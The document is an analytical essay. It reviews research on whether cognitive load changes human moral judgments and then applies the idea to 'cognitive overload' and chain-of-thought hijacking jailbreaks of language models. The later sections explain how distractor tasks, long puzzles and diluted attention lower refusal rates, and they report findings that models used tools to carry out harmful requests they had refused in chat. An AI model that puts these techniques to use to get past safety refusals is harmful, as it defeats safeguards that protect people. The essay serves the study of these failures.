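Rehren's meta-analysis covers 44 articles reporting 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies manipulated thinking with a secondary task, with fatigue or stress, with time limits, or with instructions or exercises meant to increase or reduce reflection. Rehren included only studies that asked whether an act was right or acceptable, and left out those that asked people what they would do. He also dropped four studies for lack of data. None of the four had reported a significant effect, so leaving them out is unlikely to have weakened the evidence for the theory.

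He measured each effect as Hedges' g, which is d with a slight correction for small samples, and counted it as positive if it went the way Greene's theory predicts. The pooled effect was 0.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 (p = 0.057). If half of people normally approve of a sacrifice, a g of 0.06 means that about three in a hundred answer differently. The top of the interval matters more than whether the p-value falls just above or below 0.05, because it makes an average effect of more than about six in a hundred unlikely. Research on generosity has also found a small average effect. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, cites a meta-analysis by Rand in which limiting deliberation raised generous or cooperative choices by 3.1 per cent on average.

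Rehren could use process dissociation to separate concern for outcomes from aversion to harm in twelve of the studies, with 2,577 participants. The effect on concern for outcomes was somewhat larger, at 0.11, but also more uncertain. The table gives this estimate and the other most important ones.

| Studies | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Process dissociation, concern for outcomes | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
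| Personal dilemmas only | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| High-conflict personal dilemmas only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Several manipulations combined | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |
| Successful manipulation check | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Peer-reviewed | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Not peer-reviewed | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.14 |
| All, after trim-and-fill | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| All, after PET-PEESE | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.02 |

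The average of Rehren's 21 effect sizes for cognitive load alone did not differ significantly from zero. Going by the sample sizes he lists, these came from 18 studies with about 3,600 participants in total. A single experiment would need about 4,360 people in each of two groups (15.7 / 0.06²), or 8,720 in all, to detect a g of 0.06 with 80 per cent power. The load studies combined have less than half that number, so the evidence cannot distinguish a very small effect of load from none.

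The average study in the meta-analysis had about 195 participants. If the true effect is 0.06, a study of that size has roughly a 7 per cent chance of a significant result, compared with 5 per cent if there were no effect. With 97 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.28 to be significant, which is nearly five times the assumed effect. Anyone who read only the significant results would therefore greatly overestimate the effect of load.

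The effects also vary a lot around the average. Rehren estimates that about 81 per cent of the variation among results reflects real differences between effects measured within the same study. The deadline made Tinghög's subjects more willing to push the stranger but, if anything, less willing to throw the passenger overboard. A pooled effect near zero could therefore be a mixture of real effects in opposite directions, in which case load would have no single effect on moral judgment.

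### Correcting for unpublished results

If journals prefer significant results, the average published effect will be too high. Researchers check for this by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true value and small ones should scatter widely on both sides of it, forming an upside-down funnel. Rehren's plot included small studies that favoured the theory, but the bottom left, where chance alone should have put small studies with unfavourable results, was almost empty. Egger's test, a statistical check for such asymmetry, confirmed that the plot was lopsided.

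The studies outside the peer-reviewed literature found similar results. One is C. J. Houston's 2010 Harvard master's thesis, which concludes in its title that cognitive load tasks "Do Not Interfere with Utilitarian Moral Judgment". Its three load experiments had 587 participants, about seven times as many as the widely cited 2008 experiment.

Rehren used two methods to estimate what the average would be without this bias. One of them, trim-and-fill, assumes that the funnel would be symmetrical if no results were missing. It adds a mirror image of each small study that has no counterpart on the other side, then recalculates the average. Here it added 17 results, and the estimate fell from 0.06 to −0.02.

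PET-PEESE instead draws a line through the results. It models the effect that a study finds as depending on its standard error, SE, which is large for small studies:

PET: g = b₀ + b₁ × SE

PEESE: g = b₀ + b₁ × SE²

In both equations, b₀ is the expected effect in a study so large that its standard error is zero. Researchers usually start with PET and switch to PEESE if PET indicates a real effect, because PET tends to underestimate real effects. The corrected estimate was −0.11 and significant. Because the method is known to overcorrect, Rehren interprets this as a sign that there is no overall effect and advises against the literal reading, which is that hindering deliberation makes people more utilitarian.

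Both corrections assume that small studies find larger effects because of selective publication, but there could be other reasons. Researchers may supervise subjects more closely and load them more heavily in a small laboratory experiment than in a large online survey, and the larger effect would then be genuine. Rehren found a significant effect in student samples (0.15) and no significant effect in samples of online workers. However, one subgroup out of more than twenty is a weak basis for that explanation, particularly as European samples also showed an effect of 0.15 and North American ones did not, which no version of the theory predicts.

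### What defenders of the theory can say

Including Switch and similar dilemmas does not seem to dilute the average effect. Studies that used only personal dilemmas had a smaller effect than the whole collection. Greene recommended testing the theory only on high-conflict personal dilemmas, but restricting the analysis to these raised the effect only to 0.05.

The studies with a successful manipulation check give the theory more support. Their effect of 0.11 was significant, and if the theory is right, the effect should be largest where experimenters actually hindered or encouraged deliberation. But the effect did not differ significantly from that of the other studies. The checks are also limited evidence that deliberation changed, because the most common one compares response times, and people who have to answer within a few seconds will answer faster even if their reasoning doesn't change.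 As Rehren acknowledges, a defender of the theory could conclude that most of the manipulations never worked, but ineffective manipulations could not have supported the theory either.

A more radical reply is to stop relying on hypothetical dilemmas. Quinlan and Cohen discuss an experiment in which people believed that a machine was about to shock five mice, and they could press a button to send the shock to a single mouse instead. Sixteen per cent let the five mice be shocked, compared with 34 per cent of those who only read about the situation. If hypothetical choices are a poor guide to real ones, a null result from trolley dilemmas may matter little. Rehren has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it would also weaken most of the evidence for the theory, which comes from the same kind of dilemma.

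Defenders can also cite differences between people. Across eight studies, Patil et al. found that people who reason better or more reflectively prefer utilitarian solutions, regardless of how much harm bothers them. But *Bright mind, moral mind?* reports three studies in which intelligence was unrelated to such judgments. People's inclination to reflect may matter more than their ability to do so, and load reduces only the ability.

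Rehren's meta-analysis pooled people's answers but not their response times, so it does not test the 2008 result that load slows utilitarian judgments. Load may still slow these judgments without changing them. However, the idea that utilitarian judgments are slow even without load has not held up. Tinghög and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 26 experiments in which Baron and Gürçay found that response time did not reliably predict which answer a person gave. People tend to be slow when they give an answer that is rare for the dilemma, and in Footbridge the utilitarian answer is the rare one.

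### Doing harm and doing nothing

In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, rejecting the harm means doing nothing, so someone too distracted to act looks like someone with a strong aversion to harm. In 2017 Gawronski and colleagues extended process dissociation to tell the two apart by adding dilemmas in which a moral rule requires action. Their model estimates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. In two experiments with 194 people each, load increased the preference for inaction and did not affect sensitivity to consequences.

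This result casts doubt on Conway and Gawronski's conclusion that load weakens concern for outcomes, but it does not fully explain their data. A person who does nothing rejects the harm in both versions of a dilemma, which raises the measured aversion to harm. In their 2013 study, however, load left that measure about the same. The new result is also hard to reconcile with Bago and De Neys. The lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* point out that if load makes people passive, the first answers participants gave under load in that study should have looked less utilitarian than they did.

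Reflection does not clearly make people favour consequences either. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. Greene's theory predicts the reverse.

In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025), Zheng, Wang and Tian separated harm from action more simply, by writing two versions of each of four dilemmas. In the action version of the trolley case, you can divert the trolley yourself. In the omission version, a friend is about to divert it and you can stop him, so the utilitarian choice is to do nothing. If load made people passive, it should have made them less utilitarian in the action versions and more utilitarian in the omission versions.

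Zheng and her co-authors analysed the answers of 97 students. In the action versions of the dilemmas, utilitarian choices rose from 57 per cent with an easy dot pattern to 71 per cent with a hard one (p = 0.035). In the omission versions, the difference was not significant (75 and 70 per cent). Zheng and her co-authors think that people with spare mental capacity dwell on their responsibility for a death they would cause, and that load interrupts this. If so, effortful thought favours the deontological answer, at least in these dilemmas.

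In a further experiment with 98 students, Zheng and her co-authors put a member of each student's family among those who would die. Students under high load chose the group over the relative half the time, and those under low load about a third of the time. The difference depended on the role in the story. For a railway employee in the action version, the rate rose from 10 to 50 per cent under high load, but for a military commander it hardly moved (46 and 48 per cent). They suggest that a commander's duty to the group is so strong an intuition that load does not affect the choice. They concede that Greene's theory could also explain the main result, if loyalty to the group comes first and people then need effort to weigh their own loss.

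These findings are fragile. With about 49 people per group, the experiments could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.57 or larger. The reported power of 0.98 or more is not reassuring, because it was calculated from the observed effects, which may be exaggerated. Stopping a friend also differs from letting something happen in more than one way. Baron and Goodwin's 2020 criticism of this kind of design noted that people might hold back to spare the friend's feelings, or because the friend may know something they don't. Finally, the students said what they would do, not what would be right, so Rehren's criteria would have excluded the study.

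### The critique of December 2025

Quinlan and Cohen think that the way researchers label answers is a problem even before any load is applied. Calling a yes "utilitarian" and a no "deontological", they argue, requires assuming that people use only those two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half of a group says yes, it could be that half reasoned about consequences and half about duties, that everyone guessed, or that everyone reasoned about consequences and half of them got it wrong. Researchers who start by labelling the answers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

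They also object that the theory is too vague to be falsified. It does not specify how the two processes compete or what triggers the emotional one, so when a prediction fails, a researcher can say that the dilemma was not emotional enough. The objection has some merit, and it applies to the hybrid model too. Unless someone measures the strength of the two intuitions beforehand, that model can explain a rise in utilitarian answers under load, a fall, or no change. But evidence can still count against Greene's theory. Its prediction that load makes utilitarian answers rarer was definite enough for Rehren to test, and the results gave it little support.

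Low statistical power can explain Tinghög's null result for load, so Quinlan and Cohen also go too far when they rule it out. If the true effect is 0.06, the experiment had about an 8 per cent chance of detecting it.

Their point about mistakes is the easiest for later experimenters to act on. If load or hurry makes some people answer at random, approval will move towards 50 per cent, rising in dilemmas where most people reject the action and falling where most accept it, even if nobody's moral reasoning changes. Tinghög's two most striking results fit this pattern, since approval rose under the deadline in Footbridge, where it was low, and fell under load in the fumes case, where it was high. The other results fit less well. To raise approval of pushing from 15 to 25 per cent, about 29 per cent of the hurried group would have had to guess. The same amount of guessing should have lowered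 approval in Switch from 59 to 56 per cent, but it rose to 66.

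## The idea of overload reaches language models, 2023–2024, and what each theory predicts

In 2023 and 2024, around the time that Rehren found that cognitive load had little overall effect on human moral judgments, computer scientists began to use cognitive overload to explain why language models sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Overload*, drew on psychological research on cognitive load and reported that ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other models refused harmful requests less often when overloaded. Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024), in *Cognitive Overload Attack*, reported the same for six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and argued that a model has something like a person's limited working memory, which can be overloaded by too many demands.

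In both papers, the conditions intended to add load also made the requests unfamiliar in form or harder to recognise. A model that answered a harmful request might have run short of capacity, failed to identify what was being requested, or had no training in refusing requests of that form. Psychologists mostly avoid this problem because people in a load experiment read the same plain story whether or not they have digits to remember.

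Upadhayay and his co-authors took their framework from cognitive load theory, which educational psychologists use to design lessons. The theory separates intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the material, from extraneous load, which comes from irrelevant or badly arranged information. They compare working memory partly to the context window, the most text a model can process at once. But the size of the window can't explain errors on a prompt that fits inside it. They concede that they cannot tell how difficult a task is for a model, since they don't know what it learned in training.

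Their graph of failed refusals rises steadily with load, but each point counts all the requests answered at that load or any lighter one. This running total cannot fall, so the graph does not show that heavy loads had a greater effect than light ones. Their results on harmless tasks are more informative. The models wrote programs that draw animals, and the drawings got worse as the load increased, as one would expect if all tasks share a limited capacity. However, more load also meant more text, which could have made the drawings worse for other reasons.

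Limited capacity is one of at least six possible explanations for a fall in refusals. These explanations predict different results when an experimenter varies the difficulty of a side task separately from its length.

### Unfamiliar inputs and competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had already proposed two explanations that do not involve capacity. One is mismatched generalisation, in which pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and act on some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. The other is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and some prompts bring these aims into conflict.

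One result from Wei and colleagues resembles an effect of load. GPT-4 answered one of 32 harmful requests, and Claude v1.3 answered none. When unrelated "distractor" instructions accompanied the requests, GPT-4 answered 14 and Claude 15. A psychologist might call the distractors a secondary task. Wei and colleagues treated them as a case of mismatched generalisation, arguing that safety training had not covered such prompts. If they are right, an easy secondary task in an unusual form should lower refusal as much as a hard one, and further safety training with tasks of that form should remove the effect.

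The two explanations also make different predictions about larger models. If refusals fail for lack of capacity, a more capable model should cope better with the same puzzle. Wei and colleagues expected that scale might instead make mismatched generalisation worse, because a larger model can follow more kinds of input than its safety training covers. In their tests, GPT-4 understood some unusual inputs that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly did not, and sometimes answered them when it should have refused. Developers have broadened safety training since these 2023 models, but the prediction still applies to any two models of different sizes with the same safety training.

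Refusals can also fail in a new setting when nobody is trying to get round them. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models refused in ordinary chat with what they did when they could operate software tools. Models often used a tool to carry out requests they had refused in chat, in some cases up to 66 per cent of them. The internal signal behind refusal was weaker during tool use in four of the five models, but restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe actions in most of them. So even without an added puzzle, a single cause does not seem to explain all the lost refusals.

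*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) offers a reason why safe behaviour may transfer badly. In its experiments, models learned to imitate either a teacher that did tasks safely or one that ignored safety. On the training tasks, imitating the safe teacher was about as easy as imitating the unsafe one, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. What counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways, so learning it for some tasks is little guide to the next. Attaching even an easy puzzle to a request creates a new task in this sense.

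If competing objectives explain the failures, a side task should make refusal less common when declining the harmful request would leave that task unfinished, even if the task is trivial. If a model can solve the puzzle and still decline the request, it satisfies both the instructions and its safety training, so the puzzle should not affect refusal. The strength of this conflict is uncertain. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 84 per cent of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness, so the two aims need not conflict strongly. But that study dealt with risky mistakes during legitimate tasks, and a model can keep most of its safety training and still fail to refuse when two instructions in a single prompt conflict.

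### What a shared capacity would look like

Psychologists have good reason to infer that two tasks draw on a shared capacity when each interferes with the other, as reasoning and remembering did for Baddeley and Hitch's students. If a model has such a capacity, giving it a harder side puzzle of the same length should make it refuse less often and do worse on other tasks. Telling it to put the puzzle first should reduce refusal further, and telling it to put safety first should cause more mistakes in the puzzle. If refusal fell but the model answered ordinary questions just as well alongside the same puzzle, a general shortage of capacity would be an unlikely explanation.

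Gupta and colleagues come close to the necessary design because they kept each problem fixed and changed only what surrounded it. But their prompts with a secondary task differed in length from those without one, and length alone could distinguish the two with an AUROC of 0.79. This means that a randomly chosen prompt with the task had a 79% chance of being longer than a randomly chosen prompt without it. If length gave no information, the chance would be 50%.

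The model's own output has to match in length too. A model tends to write longer working for a hard puzzle than for an easy one, so if it solves the hard puzzle before turning to the request, it will have more text in its context, even if the two prompts were equally long. A control condition could have the model copy out a passage as long as that working.

The prediction that a shortage of capacity will lower refusal assumes that the model's default is to help. If its default is to refuse anything that looks dangerous, a shortage could raise refusal.

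### Refusal as a habit or as an effort

If refusal is automatic in models, as the rejection of harm is in Greene's theory, load should not reduce refusals of harmful requests and may increase refusals of harmless ones. The opposite view is that helpfulness is automatic and overriding it to refuse takes effort, so load should reduce refusals. Some evidence supports each view.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the predictions of models with and without safety training, token by token. The predictions differed most in the first few tokens of an answer, where phrases such as "I cannot" appear. Much of the effect of safety training seems to have been to make models open certain replies with a refusal, which any language model would then naturally continue.

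In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that reasoning models mostly don't deliberate before they answer, though in principle they could. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether each of four open models would refuse, using only the model's activations at the first token of its chain of thought. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. When the researchers fixed the first fifth of a chain of thought and let the model continue it several times, the outcome rarely varied. Switching thinking on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

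Load could still disrupt this kind of automatic refusal. Ri and colleagues found that the information predicting a refusal is weak over most of the prompt and becomes strong only near the end. A puzzle in the same prompt might disturb that process even if the model needs no chain of thought to refuse.

Refusal also seems to be largely separate from moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed the open model OLMo-3 7B through its training. Information that separates moral from neutral content formed during pretraining and survived later training. The refusal direction was mostly new after safety training, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest precursor. Removing it cut refusals from 25 per cent to zero on the test requests but hardly affected the model's moral judgments. Refusal in this model therefore appears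 to depend on a narrow signal of harm rather than on moral judgment. This may not hold for other models, since refusal in Llama 3.1 8B drew on broader moral content. A narrow signal might also be easier for a busy prompt to disrupt than a broad one.

If refusal is a habit, models should also refuse some harmless requests. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reviews earlier work in which alarming words triggered refusals of safe requests. Detecting the word "kill" takes little processing, but recognizing that the user wants to kill a computer program requires combining that word with the words around it. Load might impair the second step but not the first, which would increase over-refusal.

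*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that such habits come from the wording of the training examples. Models trained on refusals that gave only a reason answered many more harmless but alarming-sounding requests than models trained on refusals that included a stock refusal statement. The reason-only models still answered few harmful requests. Telling the models to think step by step made little difference, so over-refusal probably isn't just due to too little reasoning.

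The main evidence for effort comes from *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), in which four reasoning models wrote five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers that followed different chains. This would not happen if the models had settled the outcome beforehand. On the requests for which the chain mattered most, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 often settled the outcome in its opening sentence. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety policies, reached an outcome more gradually.

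These results conflict less than they seem to. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, while Yamaguchi and colleagues focused on requests where the chain of thought determined the outcome. Even in Ri and colleagues' study, thinking changed the usual outcome for up to 30 per cent of prompts. Perhaps models handle clear-cut requests by habit but need some deliberation for borderline ones. If so, load would lower refusal mainly on borderline requests, and an experiment that used only blatantly harmful ones would miss the effect. The prediction is also clearer for reasoning models, since a model that writes no chain of thought would have to do any deliberation within its fixed number of layers.

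### How extra text dilutes attention

Attention dilution needs no assumption about effort. The model gives every earlier token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose that a request has k tokens, that the prompt contains n other tokens, and that each request token scores s points higher than each of the others. If the others score zero, each contributes e⁰ = 1 to the total, and each request token contributes eˢ. The request's share is then:

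share = k·eˢ / (k·eˢ + n)

For a request of 20 tokens with an advantage of 3, k·eˢ is about 402. The request gets half of the attention among 400 other tokens, 9 per cent among 4,000, and 1 per cent among 40,000. The formula does not include the difficulty of the other text, so 40,000 tokens of recipes dilute the request as much as 40,000 tokens of hard logic if they score the same.

A model could compensate by raising s. To keep half of the attention on the request, k·eˢ must equal n, so the advantage must be:

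s = ln(n / k)

Every tenfold increase in the other text therefore requires another 2.3 points. Because this requirement grows only with the logarithm of the length, a model can meet it by multiplying its scores by a factor that also grows logarithmically. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) builds this correction into the softmax. The last column of the table applies it to the example, with the scores set to give the same advantage of 3 at 400 tokens.

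| Other tokens | Share with s = 3 | s needed for half | Share if scores grow with log length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 3.0 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 9% | 5.3 | 24% |
| 40,000 | 1% | 7.6 | 9% |

The correction slows the decline without stopping it, because a starting advantage of 3 is too small. With an advantage of about 6 at 400 tokens, the share would stay near 95 per cent at all three lengths. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in a simplified model that too little scaling makes all tokens drift towards the same representation, while too much stops them from exchanging information.

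Real models limit how large s can get. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that when scores have an upper and a lower bound, every token's share must shrink towards zero as the text grows. They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in Google's Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of computer code. It averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one. With an advantage of 5.7, a 20-token request would keep at least half of the attention only until there were about 6,000 other tokens. But a model runs many attention operations, called heads, side by side, and the widest gap in the smaller model was 14.8. A head with that advantage would give the request nearly all of its attention even at 40,000 tokens, so the model could still pick up the request when attention in the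 average head is diluted.

The other tokens will not all score zero, either. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right amount of scaling depends on how many tokens score close to the highest. If a tenth of 4,000 other tokens scored as high as the request, its share would fall from 9 per cent to about 3. A puzzle about a related topic might therefore dilute the request more than filler of the same length would. Gupta and colleagues kept the number of distracting problems fixed and found that those resembling the target problem did more harm in arithmetic and analogies, but not where the names in the question made clear which problem was meant. An experimenter who wants to test difficulty should match the content of the easy and hard versions as well as their length.

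In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a small model trained to find documents. The relevant document's share of one layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. It is harder to explain why dilution would stop a model from refusing but not from answering, since the model also has to process what a request asks for to answer it in detail. For dilution to have this effect, either refusal must need a larger share of attention than comprehension does, or the model must start answering on weak information and look back at the request as it writes. If neither is true, dilution should produce irrelevant answers as well as missed refusals, and harmless requests should also get irrelevant answers.

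Longer input can also hurt a model's performance without diluting its attention. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between a problem and the question about it. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems perfectly, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2 per cent. Accuracy also dropped when the researchers blocked all attention to the added text, so that it took no attention from the problem and only increased the distance between the problem and the question. A fall in refusals in longer prompts therefore does not establish dilution by itself. Researchers also need to measure attention to the request, or block attention to the filler and see whether refusals come back.

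### Willingness and recognition

When refusals become less common, the model may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or just less willing to refuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates the two. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusal. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the rate on harmless ones. The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Discriminability, d′, and the criterion, c, are then:

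d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A higher c means the model is less willing to refuse either kind. The figures in this table are invented.

| Condition | H | F | Refusal gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No load | 90% | 5% | 85 points | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Less willing to refuse | 70% | 0.8% | 69 points | 2.93 | 0.94 |
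| Worse at telling requests apart | 70% | 19% | 51 points | 1.40 | 0.18 |
| More willing to refuse | 95% | 10% | 85 points | 2.93 | −0.18 |

The two middle conditions are very different, but they have the same refusal rate on harmful requests, so the difference shows only in the refusal rate on harmless ones. The refusal gap falls in both conditions, so it does not measure discriminability alone, and it does not reflect the change in the last row at all.

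Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models various system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. Changing the system prompt moved the criterion (c) much more than it moved discriminability (d′). All 13 models were more willing to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal, where c averaged 0.30, than under prompts that stressed answering, where it averaged 0.55. The largest difference in d′ that they highlight was between 2.46 and 2.25. A side task also changes the text around a request, so a load experiment could easily produce a shift in willingness that looks like a failure to recognise harm.

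Even d′ depends only on the model's behavior. If a model represents a request as harmful but doesn't act on that information, d′ will be low even though harm recognition is intact. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a harmfulness direction in models' activations that is distinct from the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of whether the instruction was harmful. Researchers can therefore measure harm recognition before the model answers and compare it with the model's response.

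Such a measurement needs its own check, because embedding a request in any task shifts a model's activations. A measure calibrated on standalone requests might therefore register a loss of recognition that never happened. It should be calibrated on requests with side tasks and tested on side tasks not used in the calibration. Each harmful request should also be paired with a harmless one of nearly the same length, topic and wording. Otherwise, a classifier might appear to detect harm when it has only learned to detect alarming vocabulary. Reblitz-Richardson used 42 such pairs to trace what refusal depends on.

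### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To separate difficulty from length, researchers need four versions of the side task: short and easy, short and hard, long and easy, and long and hard. If refusal rates on harmful requests are 90, 80, 90 and 80 per cent in that order, difficulty causes the fall, whereas rates of 90, 90, 80 and 80 per cent mean that length does. The same harmful requests and their harmless counterparts appear in all four versions, and the researchers record refusals, harm recognition and the quality of the model's other answers.

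They also need each request without a side task, because unfamiliar inputs and competing objectives could both lower refusal as soon as any side task is added, with little further change between the four versions. The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Harder task, same length | More text, same difficulty | Harmless twins | Harm recognition | What would single it out |
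|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared capacity | Refusal falls | Little change | Harder to tell apart from harmful requests | Weaker | Other tasks suffer too, and priorities shift the loss |
| Automatic refusal | Refusal holds or rises | Little change | More refusals | Intact | The rise is largest for alarming wording |
| Effortful refusal | Refusal falls | Little change | No extra refusals | Intact | Room for more thinking restores refusal |
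| Attention dilution | Little change | Refusal falls | Less relevant answers | Weaker | More attention to the request restores refusal |
| Unfamiliar input | Little change | Little change if equally familiar | No extra refusals | Could be either | Safety training with such tasks restores refusal |
| Competing objectives | Little change | Little change | No extra refusals | Intact | Refusal falls only if it would leave the task unfinished |

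Some of these predictions depend on how the experiment is designed. Very long prompts may themselves be unfamiliar, so a drop in refusals as prompts get longer could reflect gaps in safety training. A hard task may also be a rarer kind of task than an easy one. Researchers can reduce both problems by using the same kind of side task throughout, such as sums with more or fewer steps, and by including long prompts in the safety training of one version of the model.

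Several causes may also operate together. If refusal falls only when the side task is both long and hard, neither length nor difficulty explains it alone. A model might, for example, still refuse a request diluted by a long side task unless that task is also hard. Models may also differ, since refusing may take more effort for a model trained to reason about safety policies than for one without that training. Averaging over models could then hide two real effects in opposite directions, as may have happened with the human studies.

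The experiment also needs enough requests to detect a fall in refusals. Detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 680 harmful requests in each condition, if each condition uses different requests. With 32 requests per condition, the number in Wei and colleagues' smaller set, refusals would have to fall from 90 to about 62 per cent to be detected with the same power. Using the same requests in every condition usually lowers the number needed, because each request is then compared with itself.

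## Refusal after long reasoning on another problem, 2025

In October 2025, researchers reported that reasoning models rarely refused harmful requests after working through a long, harmless puzzle. OpenAI had reported roughly the opposite, that models refuse more reliably when they reason for longer. Both results could be right, because OpenAI's models were mostly reasoning about the request itself. The puzzle could have reduced refusals because it was long, because it was hard, or because it made the prompt unusual, and the 2025 experiments do little to separate these explanations.

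### Reasoning about the request

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons for some unsafe answers. A model without a chain of thought must respond immediately, even to a borderline request, and a model trained on labelled examples must infer the rules behind them. To address both problems, OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gave the model the relevant safety policies, collected the resulting chains of thought and answers, and trained the model on them with the policy text removed, so that it had to recall the policies. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a grading model with access to the policies scored the answers.

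In OpenAI's tests, the resulting o1 models gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. If the models had only become more or less likely to refuse, one of these results would have improved and the other worsened. But o1 had both learned the policies and had time to think, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has the same limitation. The model refused far more harmful requests when its system prompt contained a refusal policy to reason about, but the policy also specified what to refuse.

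Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to isolating the effect of thinking in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned without changing the models' training. Most of the tasks had a clear rule. In one, the model had to add two numbers and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker argued for a wrong answer. More reasoning usually lowered the attacker's success rate, in many cases almost to zero. They also combined 60 harmful questions from a standard test set, StrongREJECT, with 35 known ways of getting round refusals, and scored the worst tenth of the answers to each question. That score improved almost steadily as the models reasoned more.

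Forty human testers, who did not know how much o1-preview was reasoning, also found it harder to break when it reasoned more. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five settings and 22.6 at the highest. The three settings in between all averaged about 16, and each average rests on only 20 successes, so the improvement may not be steady. When the researchers tried each successful prompt at the other settings, 36 per cent worked at the lowest setting and 19 per cent at the highest.

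Longer reasoning stopped helping where the rules were unclear. When an attacking model could reword the harmful questions, it succeeded within a few attempts however long o1 reasoned. Zaremba and his co-authors think many of these successes were not really failures of the model, because the policy may allow a reworded question that shows no sign of bad intent. In their view, reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unusual case but can't make up for a missing or vague rule.

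Another exception resembled the later puzzle experiments. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops, and they warn that an attacker might cause this by giving it unrelated work. However, a confusing prompt could both prolong the reasoning and mislead the model, in which case the extra length itself did no harm.

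*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later found that extra reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but made them less robust when the intermediate reasoning was exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds most to models that are already robust, so a model with weak safety training might gain little from it.

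### Reasoning about a puzzle

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, first ran a pilot on s1-32B, an open reasoning model, using 100 harmful instructions from the HarmBench test set. The model complied with 27 per cent when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51 per cent when it reasoned as usual, and 80 per cent when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. Each figure has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, so chance does not plausibly explain the differences.

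The pilot is evidence against OpenAI's expectation, but it doesn't test cognitive load, because the extra reasoning was about the harmful request rather than a side task. The extended condition also changed the wording of the prompt, so the jump from 51 to 80 per cent may have come from the instruction rather than the longer reasoning. Because the pilot had no harmless requests, it can't show whether the model became worse at recognising harm or more willing to answer any request.

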